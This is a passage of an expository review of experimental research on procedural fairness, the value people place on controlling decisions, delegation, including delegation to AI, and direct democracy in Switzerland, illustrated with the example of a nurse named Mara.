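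Their finding and Folger's are compatible if people's reaction to a hearing that changes nothing depends on whether they think the decision-maker listened. If they think he did, the procedure seems fair and they mind the bad result less. If they think he had already made up his mind, they see an unfair procedure as well as a bad result, the combination that Brockner and Wiesenfeld found people resent most.

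The evidence from the 45 samples has limits. "Procedure" in these studies includes advance notice and politeness as well as voice. Brockner and Wiesenfeld thought the reactions too varied to combine in a meta-analysis, so they give no average effect size. The studies they describe in detail are those that found a significant interaction. Hildreth and colleagues looked for an interaction and didn't find one. In their second contest, voice had no reliably greater effect on losers than on winners, and winning improved entrants' feelings about the session more than voice did.

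The pattern also sometimes reverses when researchers ask people what they think of themselves. A likely reason is that people find it harder to blame a fair procedure for a bad outcome. A nurse who loses a promotion after a careless interview can blame the interviewer, but after a thorough one she may have to conclude that the other candidate was better.

### Rules that people voted for

Some experiments test whether having a say changes what people do. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) had 276 Brown University students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. In each round, a player chose whether to cooperate with one other member of the group. If both cooperated, they earned 50 points each, and if neither did, they earned 40 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the other with 10. By the tenth round, only 7% of players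 were cooperating.

The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the 60 points to 48. In some groups the computer counted the votes. In the others it ignored them and chose at random whether to impose the fine. Players were shown which had happened. This tests decision control more than voice, since the votes decided the outcome in the groups where they were counted. But it holds the rule constant, so any difference in behaviour must come from how the rule came about or from who was in the group.

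In the first round with the fine, 72% of players cooperated if their group had voted for it and 50% if the computer had imposed it. Part of that gap arises because groups that pass a fine contain more people who wanted one, and those people cooperate more anyway. But the experimenters knew how everyone had voted, even where the votes didn't count, so they could compare students who had voted the same way. Among those who had voted for the fine, 82% cooperated when the vote had decided the outcome and 58% when the computer had. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41% and 42%, so deciding by vote made almost no difference to their cooperation at first.

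The players may not have valued the vote for its own sake. Even with the fine in force, a player can expect to gain by cooperating only if they are at least 94% sure that the other player will cooperate too. A successful vote could give them that confidence by showing that much of the group wanted the fine. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran extra sessions with 148 students, who saw some information about the votes even when the computer ignored them. Among supporters of the fine who knew that at least two members of their group had voted for it, 62.5% cooperated when the computer imposed it. That is well short of 82%, and the experimenters attribute only about a fifth of the effect to such information. But they acknowledge that a vote may help people coordinate in other ways, for example by making cooperation the norm.

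*The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) reports a later experiment with a task that required no coordination. At the University of York, 216 students spent 20 minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers, and could use the internet whenever they got bored. Students in each group of three earned either a flat £8 each or a piece rate of 25 pence per correct answer, and nobody's pay depended on anyone else's work. Some groups voted on the scheme, and the computer chose for the rest. After an adjustment for how students had voted, those in the voting groups averaged 44.6 correct answers under the piece rate, compared with 41.0 in the other groups. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Without the adjustment, it would have been nearly twice as large and statistically significant, because students who are better at adding tend to vote for piece rates.

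The economists suggest that voting matters mainly when people's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. They may be right, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of about nine sums, or more than a fifth. The two experiments also differ in that the York students whose computer chose the scheme had never voted, whereas everyone at Brown had voted and some then learned that their votes hadn't counted. Dal Bó and colleagues say part of the original effect may have been a reaction to this. If so, some of the gap between 82% and 58% reflects annoyance at an ignored vote, much like the frustration effect, even though these students got the rule they had asked for.

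Other experiments on voted rules have produced mixed results. Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, cite about two dozen papers that found some benefit from democratic choice and around sixteen with mixed, null or negative results. They conclude that the benefit does not hold in general. In one experiment they review, adopting a penalty by vote made its supporters contribute more to a common fund but made the outvoted minority contribute less, and the two effects cancelled out. In another, the benefit was much larger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. That fits the idea that a vote works as a signal, because one person's vote reveals more about a likely partner in a small group. It is less clear why the effect would shrink so fast if people felt more committed to a rule because they had helped to choose it, though a single vote also carries less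 weight in a group of ten.

### Consultation as a substitute for power

Cohen's warning about worker participation applies most strongly to voice that comes too late to change the decision, because such voice can make an unfair procedure feel fair without the employer giving up any power. In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment, the experimenter raised fairness ratings by 0.72 points just by listening for a few minutes.

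If Cohen is right, high fairness ratings are poor evidence that a procedure is fair, and a firm that surveys its staff after a consultation may be measuring how well the consultation convinced them they were treated fairly. The frustration effect gives workers some protection, but only if they notice that nobody acts on what they say. If a ward manager asks for preferences every month and ignores them, the staff will probably notice within a few months. If a company consults its staff only once, about closing the plant, they may never have the chance to see a pattern.

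Asking for someone's views after a decision has been made isn't always deceptive, though. One manager can tell Mara that the roster is already at the printer's and still ask what is wrong with it. Another might let her think that Saturday's shifts could still change. If she filled in a fairness questionnaire afterwards, she might well give the second manager the same score as the first.

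## What people will pay to keep a decision in their own hands

People give up nothing when they rate fairness, so some economists have instead measured how much money people will give up to make a decision themselves. This amount is called the control premium. If the outcomes are otherwise equal, it measures $d$, the part of a choice's value that doesn't come from getting a better result.

A boss who refuses to delegate may simply expect her subordinate to do the job badly, so it is hard to hold outcomes equal when measuring how much people value control. To address this, Bartling and colleagues first had people decide when they would hand over a decision with uncertain payoffs, and later had them put a price on the same gambles with no decision attached.

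### The delegation game

Each participant was either a principal, who started with the right to decide, or an agent, who might receive it. Both chose one of two projects and an effort level from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance that the project would succeed. In most games, the principal earned more from one project and the agent more from the other. The cost of effort, in points, rose with the square of the effort. In the games where effort was cheaper, an effort of 60 cost 36 points. Only the choices of the person who ended up with the decision took effect, and only that person paid for effort.

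The principal also named a minimum effort. If the agent had chosen at least that much, he got the decision, and otherwise she kept it. Neither saw the other's choices first. If she set the minimum too low, she might hand the decision to an agent whose effort was so low that she would rather have kept it, and if she set it too high, she might keep a decision she would rather have handed over. Her best minimum was therefore the effort at which she didn't mind who decided.

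Suppose Mara, the nurse, plays as a principal. Her preferred project pays her 220 points if it succeeds, the agent's preferred project pays her 190, and failure pays her 100 either way. If she cares only about her average winnings, her best effort is 60, which costs her 36 points and leaves her with an average of 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136. If the agent decides, she has no effort cost and earns an average of 100 + 0.9$e$ points, where $e$ is his effort. This equals 136 when $e$ is 40, so she should accept any agent who works at least that hard. But suppose she will only hand over the decision if his effort is at least 65. At 65 she would earn an average of 158.5 points, which she treats as no better than 136 from deciding herself, so keeping the decision is worth 22.5 points to her.

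Most people also care about risk. Mara would end up with 184 or 64 points if she decided, and with 190 or 100 if the agent did, so a cautious person might accept a lazier agent just to avoid the wider spread. The second stage corrects for this. The experimenters turned each principal's choices into ten pairs of gambles, without telling her where they came from, and asked for her certainty equivalent for each gamble, meaning the sure payment she would find just as good. The computer then drew a random amount. She received it if it was at least as high as her answer, and otherwise she played the gamble. Her answer affected whether she played but not the amount on offer, so she had no reason to exaggerate. Each gamble also paid another participant what the agent would have earned, so that any generosity or envy affected both stages alike.

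Call the gamble she faces when she decides $C$, for control, and the one she faces when an agent just meets her minimum $D$, for delegation. Since she is indifferent at that point,

$$CE(C) + v_C = CE(D) + v_D$$

where $CE$ is the certainty equivalent, and $v_C$ and $v_D$ are what she gains from deciding and from delegating as such. Rearranging gives

$$v_C - v_D = CE(D) - CE(C)$$

The left-hand side is $d$. The right-hand side is how much more the delegation gamble had to be worth than the control gamble before Mara would delegate. The difference is 158.5 − 136 = 22.5 points, or 16.5% of the control gamble's value.

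Bartling and colleagues had each principal play ten such games and found an average premium of 16.7%. The premium was larger when the stakes were larger, and smaller when the principal's and the agent's interests conflicted. The effect of conflict is evidence against distrust as the explanation, because we would expect distrustful principals to be most reluctant to give up a decision when the agent wanted a different project.

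That effect could have a more mundane explanation, though. The calculation assumes that principals expected every agent to pick his own favourite project. A principal who hoped for a generous agent would have accepted a lower effort, so the calculation would understate her premium. The error would be largest where the two projects paid her very different amounts.

### Teams, and a possible mistake

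Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne with the original instructions and software. Their 60 individual principals had an average premium of 17.0%, almost identical to the original figure. The researchers also formed 30 teams of two, who could chat online and had to agree on every choice. The teams' average premium was 17.6%, although the researchers had expected teams to care more about the money and less about who decided.

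Within that average, the premium was 38.7% for the nine teams in which at least one member said afterwards that they had felt excluded or had given up at some point, and 8.6% for the other 21. In four of the ten games, the premium for those 21 teams was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Buffat and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and nine teams are too few for a firm conclusion. People whose partner ignores them may cling to whatever control they have left. Or perhaps teams that talk things through make fewer mistakes, in which case part of the individuals' premium could also come from mistakes.

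A principal could easily make the mistake of demanding that the agent work as hard as she would herself. In Mara's game, she would set a minimum of 60 instead of 40, which produces a premium of 13% even if she has no taste for control. If a principal who cared only about average winnings made this mistake in all ten games, her premium would average about 15%, close to the real figure. The premium would also be smaller when interests conflict, as Bartling and colleagues found. In four of the games, where the agent's project gives the principal only half the gain of her own, it would be zero.

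But the individual principals in Cologne had a premium clearly above zero in every game, including those four, so this mistake can't explain everything. Bartling and colleagues also argue that limited rationality doesn't explain their result. Still, some of the 17% may come from principals who misjudged what to ask of an agent. A design without effort levels would avoid this problem.

### Paying to choose between equally good options

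Freundt and colleagues used such a design. Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery stayed the same throughout, paying 600 points with a probability of 25% and 1,600 with a probability of 75%. The other paid either 600 points or a larger prize, with equal chances. A computer program adjusted the larger prize after each choice to find the value at which the participant liked both lotteries equally. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, that value is 2,100 points, while a cautious person needs a bigger prize.

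Participants then got ten offers. In each, they could choose between their two equally good lotteries themselves, at a price, or let another participant choose for them. That person received the same payment whichever lottery they chose. The price ranged from 600 points to minus 600, with negative prices being bonuses for choosing. Anyone who cared only about the outcome should refuse to pay and accept any bonus.

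Of 1,422 people, 53.8% were willing to pay to choose, 19.1% were indifferent, and 27.1% were willing to pay not to choose, perhaps because even a trivial choice takes some effort. On average, people would pay 67 points to choose, or 5.0% of the lotteries' expected value. The median was only 12 points, less than 1%, so the typical participant cared very little about choosing. A substantial number cared quite a lot, though. People who wanted to choose would give up 14% of the expected value on average, and people who wanted to avoid choosing would give up 9%.

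If the program had misjudged someone's preferences, she might have preferred one lottery and paid to make sure she got it. Freundt and colleagues checked for this in several ways. About half the participants had made choices consistent enough for the program to locate their indifference point precisely. Their average premium was 5.6%, while any remaining difference between the lotteries was worth less than 1% to them. The 743 people who kept the choice and then had to make it were almost evenly split, with 49.3% taking the first lottery. People who said they trusted others were no less willing to pay. Measurement error therefore seems unlikely to account for the result, although the researchers left out 370 people, about a fifth of the sample, because they couldn't find an indifference point for them.

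Freundt and colleagues think their figure of 5.0% is so much lower than 16.7% because their method more thoroughly removes other influences, including uncertainty about what the other person will do. The two experiments also gave people control over different things. Principals who kept the decision set their own effort and determined someone else's pay, whereas Freundt and colleagues' participants only picked a lottery.

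### Self-reliance or dislike of interference

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, investigated why principals keep control. They ran the delegation game in France and Japan with three kinds of agent. Some principals faced a person, as in the original experiment. Others faced a computer program that always picked the agent's project and chose its effort at random. The rest faced the same program, but its decisions also determined the pay of a person who had no say.

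Principals might keep a decision because they want independence (nobody else decides for them), power over another person's pay, or self-reliance (seeing their own decision carried out). When the alternative is a program and nobody else is affected, only self-reliance can matter, so the premium in that version measures it. Adding the passive person makes power a possible motive, and replacing the program with a human agent does the same for independence.

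The premium against the program alone was 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan. In France, power added 5.9 points and independence subtracted 1.1, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. In Japan, both estimates were negative, at −9.5 and −12.1 points, with weak evidence that they differed from zero. Ferreira and colleagues had expected all three motives to matter and were surprised that only self-reliance did. Each version had only about 40 to 60 principals per country, so the experiment could have missed modest effects of power and independence.

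Neri and Rommeswinkel reached nearly the opposite conclusion with an auction. A participant bid for the right to pick one of two cards, worth, for example, 85 and 15 points to him. He bid without knowing which card was better, but would find out before picking. If his bid failed, another participant would pick according to her own interests, which left him with an even chance of either card. Winning was therefore worth 35 points to someone indifferent to risk, and more to someone who disliked it. Neri and Rommeswinkel measured each bidder's attitude to risk separately and found that bidders valued the right more than their risk attitudes could explain, by about 20% of the gap between the two payoffs, or 14 points in this example.

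In one version, the winning bidder had no choice to make, because his box held a single card that always paid him the higher amount. If people were paying for the freedom to choose, they should have bid less than in the standard version, but in most rounds they bid more. They also bid about the same whether or not their pick could affect the other participant's pay, which is evidence against a desire for power as the motive. The remaining explanation, a wish to avoid interference, best fit the behavior of between 56% and 77% of the bidders, depending on the version and the method of analysis.

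The designs explain much of the disagreement. In both experiments, the researchers attribute to their main motive whatever remains after they have removed the others. Ferreira and colleagues count the whole premium against a program as self-reliance, including any part that arises because principals demand too much effort by mistake. In Neri and Rommeswinkel's auction, losing always meant that another person would choose, so someone who overbid because he enjoyed winning auctions would look like someone who disliked interference. The separate test of risk attitudes helps, since only chance decided there, but it used a list of sure payments rather than a bid.

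Ferreira and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. Their principals had already chosen a project and an effort level and were waiting to hear whether those choices would count, while the bidders didn't yet know which card they wanted. People who want to see their finished decision carried out may not care who else would decide instead. For example, a nurse who has spent an evening on a roster may resent having it replaced by a computer program's as much as by her manager's, but if she hasn't started, she may object only to the manager making it.

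Freundt and colleagues' coin-toss experiment fits this, because their participants also paid before choosing anything. The average premium was 67 points when another person would otherwise choose and 33 when a coin would. Among the most consistent participants, it fell from 76 points to 15, which was not distinguishable from zero. Those figures favour Neri and Rommeswinkel, but only 97 of the most consistent participants faced the coin, and people who leave a choice to a coin may feel they are still deciding. Freundt and colleagues say they can't rule out that some people simply dislike random choices between equally good options.

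Experiments on trust provide some further evidence that people dislike interference. According to Neri and Rommeswinkel, Bohnet and Zeckhauser showed in 2004 that people want better odds before they will depend on another person than on a random device. Butler and Miller found in 2016 that people wanted more compensation for the risk when the other person could act with full intention. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed their result to fear of betrayal, though they acknowledged that it could also reflect a reluctance to give up control.

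### Overconfidence, luck and small sums

People may keep decisions because they overrate their own ability. This is a serious concern in the experiment that gave the control premium its name, published by Owens, Grossman and Fackler in 2014. As Neri and Rommeswinkel describe it, participants could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. The researchers also asked participants how likely they and their partners were to get it right. Participants bet on themselves more often than their stated beliefs justified. Suppose Mara gives herself a 60% chance and her partner 70%, then bets on herself. Both estimates may be wrong, but according to them she has lowered her chance of winning by ten percentage points.

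Overconfidence therefore explains the result only if people were more confident than they admitted, which is possible, since rating yourself above a partner can feel immodest. The partner didn't know that anyone was betting on her and made no decision for anyone, so people were paying to depend on their own performance, which is closer to self-reliance than to escaping interference. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot reported in 2017 that people also delegate too little when they face losses as well as gains.

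Skill can't matter in the delegation game, because an effort of 60 gives a 60% chance of success whoever chooses it. But Mara might feel that a 60% chance is safer when she is in charge. This belief that one can influence pure luck is called the illusion of control. It would raise her minimum effort in the first stage but have no effect in the second, where nobody decides anything, so it would look just like a control premium. Bartling and colleagues measured susceptibility to the illusion with a separate task. Neither they nor Buffat and colleagues found any relation between susceptibility and the premium.

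They also found no relation with loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. A general measure of loss aversion may not capture how people feel about giving up a right they already hold, and the principals did start with the right to decide. But Neri and Rommeswinkel's bidders started without it and still paid extra to get it.

The sums in all these experiments are small. In Freundt and colleagues' online experiment, the average premium was worth less than 7 pence, and people may pay that much out of curiosity or to have something to do. When the researchers repeated the experiment with students in Fribourg for higher stakes, the average was 43 points, or about 22 Swiss centimes. In points, that was not significantly different from the online result, although the median student would pay nothing. Bartling and colleagues doubled the payoffs in half of their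 games, and the premium didn't shrink. This suggests that people don't pay it only because the sums are trivial, but it is weak evidence about sums that would change their lives. The self-employed may give up far more money to be their own boss, but their jobs also differ in other ways.

In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options in a policy setting that didn't affect them personally. An overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake. The questions were more serious than a choice between lotteries, but participants didn't have to give up anything of their own.

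## When people prefer to hand decisions to someone else

In Freundt and colleagues' experiments, 27.1% of participants would pay not to choose. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues found in *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (2025) that many more people will give up a decision if keeping it takes thought. In their main experiment, 674 participants recruited online in the United States each faced 16 investment problems. A typical problem offered a sure $2 or one of four gambles, ranging from an equal chance of $3 or $1.50 to an equal chance of $6 or nothing. Participants could pay 25 cents to pick an option themselves, or accept for free whatever another participant, "Pat", had picked. They never saw Pat's picks, but they knew that Pat usually made the most common choice.

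Some participants had already picked an option for every problem in an earlier round. If they kept control, their earlier pick counted and they didn't have to choose again. They let Pat decide 31% of the time. Others were seeing the problems for the first time and had to pick an option whenever they kept control. They let Pat decide 55% of the time. A third group had been through the problems before but had to pick again if they kept control, and they let Pat decide 46% of the time.

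Participants learned nothing about Pat or their own winnings between rounds, so new information can't explain the differences. Those who were new to a problem may not have known how much they would gain by picking for themselves, which would make control look less valuable. But about half of the third group saw a reminder of their earlier pick, and they still gave up control 49% of the time. Unlike the first group, they could also change their minds, so if anything control should have been worth more to them.

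These percentages show how easily the wish for control shifts, but they don't measure $d$, the value of choosing apart from its results, because participants often had reason to prefer their own option to Pat's. We would conclude from the first version alone that people usually insist on choosing, and from the second alone that they slightly prefer not to. The same effect may explain part of the gap between the control premiums of 16.7% and 5.0% in the willingness-to-pay experiments. Bartling and colleagues' principals had to choose a project and an effort level whoever ended up deciding, so delegating didn't spare them any thinking, whereas Freundt and colleagues' participants could avoid a choice by giving it up.

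People may also become attached to a choice they have already made. Another experiment by Dykstra and colleagues separates this from the effort of thinking by having participants decide whether to keep control of each problem before picking an option. Those who had to pick an option either way gave up control 43% of the time, compared with 52% for those who could mostly avoid picking by giving up control. Neither group had already made a choice, so the nine-point gap probably reflects effort. The gap in the main experiment was much larger, at 24 points, so attachment may also have contributed there.

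Participants did care who would decide instead. When they knew that Pat made unusual choices, they gave up control 17 percentage points less often. When the alternative was a random pick, participants new to the problems still gave up control 36% of the time. In the problem described above, the riskiest gamble pays $3 on average and a random pick pays $2.50, so someone who cared only about average winnings would be 25 cents worse off giving up control, even after saving the fee.

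People also misjudge who wants to hand decisions to someone else. A separate group of participants guessed that women would give up control 11 to 12 percentage points more often than men. The real difference was 5 points in one version of the experiment and zero in the other. A manager who makes the same mistake might stop asking women on her staff about decisions they would rather make themselves.

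### Too many options

If thinking about options puts people off, more options should put them off more. Psychologists call this effect choice overload. In the best-known study of it, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a jam-tasting table in a California grocery store. When the table had 24 jams, 3% of the shoppers who stopped bought jam, compared with 30% when it had six.

Later studies often failed to find that more options make people less willing to choose, so this doesn't seem to be a general rule. In 2010 Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, though the results varied widely. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman argued in a 2015 meta-analysis that large selections do put people off when the options are hard to compare or when people don't know what they want.

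Dykstra and colleagues' results also suggest that the number of options isn't the main factor in whether people give up control. Having to choose afresh raised the share who gave up control by 23 percentage points in problems with five options and by 29 in problems with three. The three-option problems involved small chances of large prizes, though, so they may have been harder in other ways. The jam study is evidence that people avoid some choices, but not that they want someone else to choose for them, since shoppers who left without jam hadn't handed the decision to anyone.

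### Avoiding blame

A person who makes a decision can be blamed for it. In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), groups of four students in Zurich divided 20 points. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and the second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. He could also hand the decision to the second player. In some sessions, one of the other two players could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

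The share of first players who handed over the decision was 17% when nobody could punish and 56% when punishment was possible. A first player who chose the unequal split himself lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If he delegated and the second player chose it, he lost only 1.31 and the second player lost 3.96. Delegating therefore earned first players the most, 5.93 points on average, compared with less than 5 for choosing either split directly. When students played ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and punishers didn't become any harsher toward them.

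People shift blame most easily onto another person. First players who left the decision to a die still lost 2.98 points if it produced the unequal split. But *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that delegating to a person protected first players from blame even when that person could only choose between two unfair outcomes.

Most of this behaviour is instrumental, since the first player delegates to keep his points. The 17% who delegated when nobody could punish them may have wanted to avoid feeling greedy, which would belong in $d$, but they were only six of 35 people. Bartling and Fischbacher also quote a real firm that supplies temporary executives to companies in trouble. It advertises that these executives can make the unpopular decisions and leave, so that nobody resents the permanent leadership when it starts. A ward manager could do much the same by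 letting a committee of nurses draw up the Christmas roster. The nurses would gain decision control, but everyone who had to work would be angry with them.

### Decisions too painful to make

Some decisions are hard to live with even if nobody else blames the person who made them. *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) begins with the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande, who wanted doctors he had never met to choose his premature daughter's treatment. He feared he couldn't live with the guilt if he chose and something went wrong.

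Botti and colleagues analysed interviews with 19 parents whose newborn babies had died after life support was withdrawn. The nine American parents had made the decision themselves, while doctors had made it for the ten French parents. The parents who had decided felt worse. But French doctors gave parents less information, American hospitals changed the medical team more often, and the two countries differ in how much people trust doctors. Any of these could have affected how the parents felt.

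To separate the effect of deciding from the effect of country, Botti and colleagues had students at Cornell University imagine being such parents. In some versions they had to choose, and in others the doctors chose. According to Medical Xpress' *Tragic choices* (2009), a press release, those who chose were more confident about the decision but also more distressed. They disliked having to decide, but the other students also disliked having the doctors decide for them. In a final study, people who made the choice felt better if the doctors had described withdrawing treatment as "the only thing to do". That fits Botti and colleagues' explanation that the pain comes from seeing oneself as the cause of the death. Students imagining a death may not react as parents do, but their answers resembled the parents' accounts.

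*Living with a Crucial Decision* draws on interviews with 164 parents in France three years after their newborn's death. They most valued decisions they felt they had shared with the doctors. Those who felt they had decided alone, after the doctors had informed them, described anxiety and abandonment. When the doctors decided, parents had a good experience only if the doctors had also communicated well. The parents were describing their own roles, and those who coped better may have been more likely to remember the decision as shared. Still, this suggests that people can want a voice, and even some influence, without wanting sole control over the decision. *How parents derive their informed role preferences for end-of-life medical decision-making* notes that medical guidelines in various countries already prescribe shared decisions in such cases.

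### Leaving politics to others

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse claim that most Americans want little say in politics. They base this partly on a national survey in which 86% agreed that elected officials should stop talking and take action, and 60% agreed that compromise is really selling out on one's principles. Just under a third thought government would run better if successful business people made the decisions, and about as many said the same of unelected experts.

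The two most popular statements are complaints about politicians. Someone can agree with both and still want a say, perhaps a bigger one. Only the last two statements involve handing decisions to someone else, and most people rejected each of them.

The political scientist Michael Neblo and colleagues replied to *Stealth Democracy* in a 2010 article, *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?* They asked Americans whether they would take part in discussions about policy, and gave some of them a real invitation to an online session with their member of Congress. Interest was much more widespread than *Stealth Democracy* implies. The keenest were often people unlikely to take part in ordinary party politics, which suggests that many of them stay away because of how politics works now and would join in if it worked better.

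This evidence is stronger than a survey alone because people received real invitations. But a session with a member of Congress offers voice rather than decision control. People could welcome the chance to talk to a representative who listens and still prefer to leave the vote on the bill to her. So the two sides may disagree more about whether people want to be heard than about whether they want decision control.

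### Handing decisions to AI

People often refuse to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than they do. They may distrust machines, or they may be reluctant to let anyone else decide. To compare these explanations, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, offered the same participants both an AI and a human agent, in one experiment on hiring and another on forecasting. Participants used both agents too little, even when they knew the agents performed better, but they handed decisions to the AI more readily than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that a general preference for making one's own decisions may matter more than distrust of AI. Participants' greater reluctance to delegate to the human also fits Neri and Rommeswinkel's idea that people dislike interference from other people in particular.

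People show the same preference for the AI in moral decisions. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked participants to choose between two donations, $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin supplements for seven children. Some participants could hand the choice to an AI, and others could hand it to another participant. In the first study, whose participants were mostly students, 17% of those offered the AI handed over the choice, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. In larger German and American samples, the figures were 27.8% for the AI and 18.3% for a person. Most participants kept the decision in every case.

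In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%, but there were only 27 of them. Hüholt and Szech suspect that people praise the AI partly as an excuse for delegating. Participants rated its ability at 2.81 out of 5 when they could give it a real decision, 2.63 when the decision was hypothetical and 2.47 when they could delegate only to a person. Another possible explanation for the higher ratings is that people think harder about what an AI can do when something depends on it.

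Participants with a real decision also gave it to the AI more often than those with a hypothetical one (29.7% against 25.9%). Those who kept a hypothetical decision never had to make it, so some of that difference could come from participants with a real decision avoiding the effort of choosing. But avoiding effort should also have increased delegation to people, which was less common when the decision was real (15.9% against 20.7%).

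How much control matters to people depends on what they get in exchange. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) reports three experiments with about 210 participants each. Participants compared a human expert with an algorithm, each of which either needed their approval or acted without it. For imagined stock market investments, an expected return of 21% rather than 3% had a large effect on which one they preferred, while the right to approve decisions had a small effect. When they invested a real £1, approval had no detectable effect. When they were choosing a romantic date, however, approval mattered more than whether the match was 95% or 75% accurate.

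People may well care more about choosing their dates than their shares. But the experiments also offered a sevenfold difference in returns and a much smaller difference in accuracy, so the result depends partly on the numbers Schaap and Bosse picked. Keeping approval might have mattered more if the better investment had paid 11% instead of 10%.

Respondents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* made similar distinctions between everyday tasks. On a scale from 0 (the AI should do none of the task) to 4 (all of it), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, but mental health and emotional support averaged only 1.51. Across all tasks, 15% of answers assigned the AI all of the task and 16% assigned it none. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it, even after the researchers adjusted for trust in the AI. All the respondents had used AI before and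 most liked it, so the general public may be more cautious.

Many of them wanted to hand over the work but not the decision. One, for example, would let an AI find appointment times but wanted to approve the appointment before the AI confirmed it. Only 8.8% of written answers explicitly asked for review or the final say, but the researchers had asked how the AI should do the task, not who should have the final say. Negotiators in *Choose Your Agent* (2026) likewise preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, although they gained less as a result.

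Willingness to delegate also depends on the kind of algorithm. When TWI, a Swiss economics institute, studied choices between lotteries, most people delegated to an algorithm that maximized average winnings, but clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to choose as they would have. An algorithm that copied their taste should have appealed to people who mainly wanted to save effort, so those who delegated seem to have wanted a better decision than their own.

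### Keeping the right to decide

Everyone who gave up a decision in Dykstra and colleagues' experiments did so voluntarily, one problem at a time, and could keep the next decision, which is very different from having no decision to make in the first place.

Suppose that in half the months Mara's manager knows better than she does which shifts will be calm, so letting him pick is worth €6 more to her than picking herself. In the other months her childcare times change, and letting him pick would leave her €10 worse off. If she can decide each month whether to delegate, she does so half the time and gains an average of €3 a month compared with always choosing for herself. If the hospital gives him the decision permanently, she loses €2 a month on average. Losing the right to decide would therefore leave her €5 a month worse off, a loss that someone who saw only how often she delegates might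 underestimate.

Mara's loss in this example is purely instrumental, but people may also resent losing the choice itself. According to *Assistant or Actor* (2026), *Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation* (Adam, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) found that people feel more in control and more satisfied when they start the handover themselves. When the system starts it, they may respond with reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that someone has threatened or removed.

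For tragic decisions, though, the right to choose may itself be a burden. Parents who hand the choice back to the doctors may still feel responsible for the result, whereas parents who never had the choice can't blame themselves for using it badly. Botti and colleagues compared people who chose with people whose doctors chose, so their results don't show how parents feel after turning down the choice.

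A right to take a decision back can also be worth less in practice than it seems. Once Mara has left her shifts to the manager for a few months, she has no recent choice of her own to fall back on and must think the options through from the start if she takes over again. Dykstra and colleagues' participants gave up control most often in that position. People in the TWI study also tended to stick with their first decision about whether to delegate, so Mara might keep leaving her shifts to the manager even in months when she would do better choosing them herself.

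## Direct democracy and life satisfaction in Switzerland and beyond

People who pay to keep a decision, or give one up to save themselves the trouble, show what they want at that moment, but they may be wrong about what would make their lives better. If control is a source of well-being, people who have more of it should be more satisfied with their lives. Switzerland is a convenient place to test this because its 26 cantons share a national government but give their citizens very different powers over cantonal matters such as schools, welfare and policing.

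In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (2000) compared Swiss residents' life satisfaction with an index of direct democracy in their cantons. In a 1992 survey, 6,134 residents rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10. The average was 8.2, and 29% gave the top score. Swiss citizens can launch an initiative, which puts a new law or constitutional change to a popular vote, or a referendum, which lets voters block a law or an item of spending. Cantons differ in how many signatures citizens need, how long they have to collect them, and how large an expense must be before they can challenge it. The index runs from 1, where these rights are hard to use, to 6, where they are easy to use. Geneva had the lowest score, 1.75, and Basel-Landschaft the highest, 5.69.

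After adjusting for age, education, family, work, income and type of community, Frey and Stutzer found that each extra point on the index was associated with a rise of 2.8 percentage points in the share of people who were completely satisfied. The gap in the index between Geneva and Basel-Landschaft corresponds to a difference of 11 points in that share. By the same estimates, the share was 2.9 points higher in the second-lowest income group than in the lowest, and 21.1 points lower among unemployed people than among employed people.

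An effect half the size of unemployment's seems very large for this kind of power, especially since Swiss citizens everywhere have the same rights in national votes. One possible explanation is that contented people create democratic institutions. Frey and Stutzer reply that citizens won these rights in the nineteenth century by fighting parliaments and industrial interests, and that the cantons' ranking changed little between 1970 and 1996. This is a fair answer to the claim that happiness produces referendums, but it doesn't rule out that something equally old and stable, such as a region's culture, affects both happiness and institutions.

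### Citizens and foreigners

If direct democracy makes people happier, it may be only because they like the policies it produces. Politicians who know that voters can overrule them have reason to stay close to what voters want. To separate this effect from the value of taking part, Frey and Stutzer compared Swiss citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same cantonal policies but generally can't vote.

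| | Canton with weak rights | Canton with strong rights |
|---|---|---|
| **Swiss citizen** | Less say, and policies further from what voters want | More say, and policies closer to what voters want |
| **Foreign resident** | No say, and policies further from what voters want | No say, and policies closer to what voters want |

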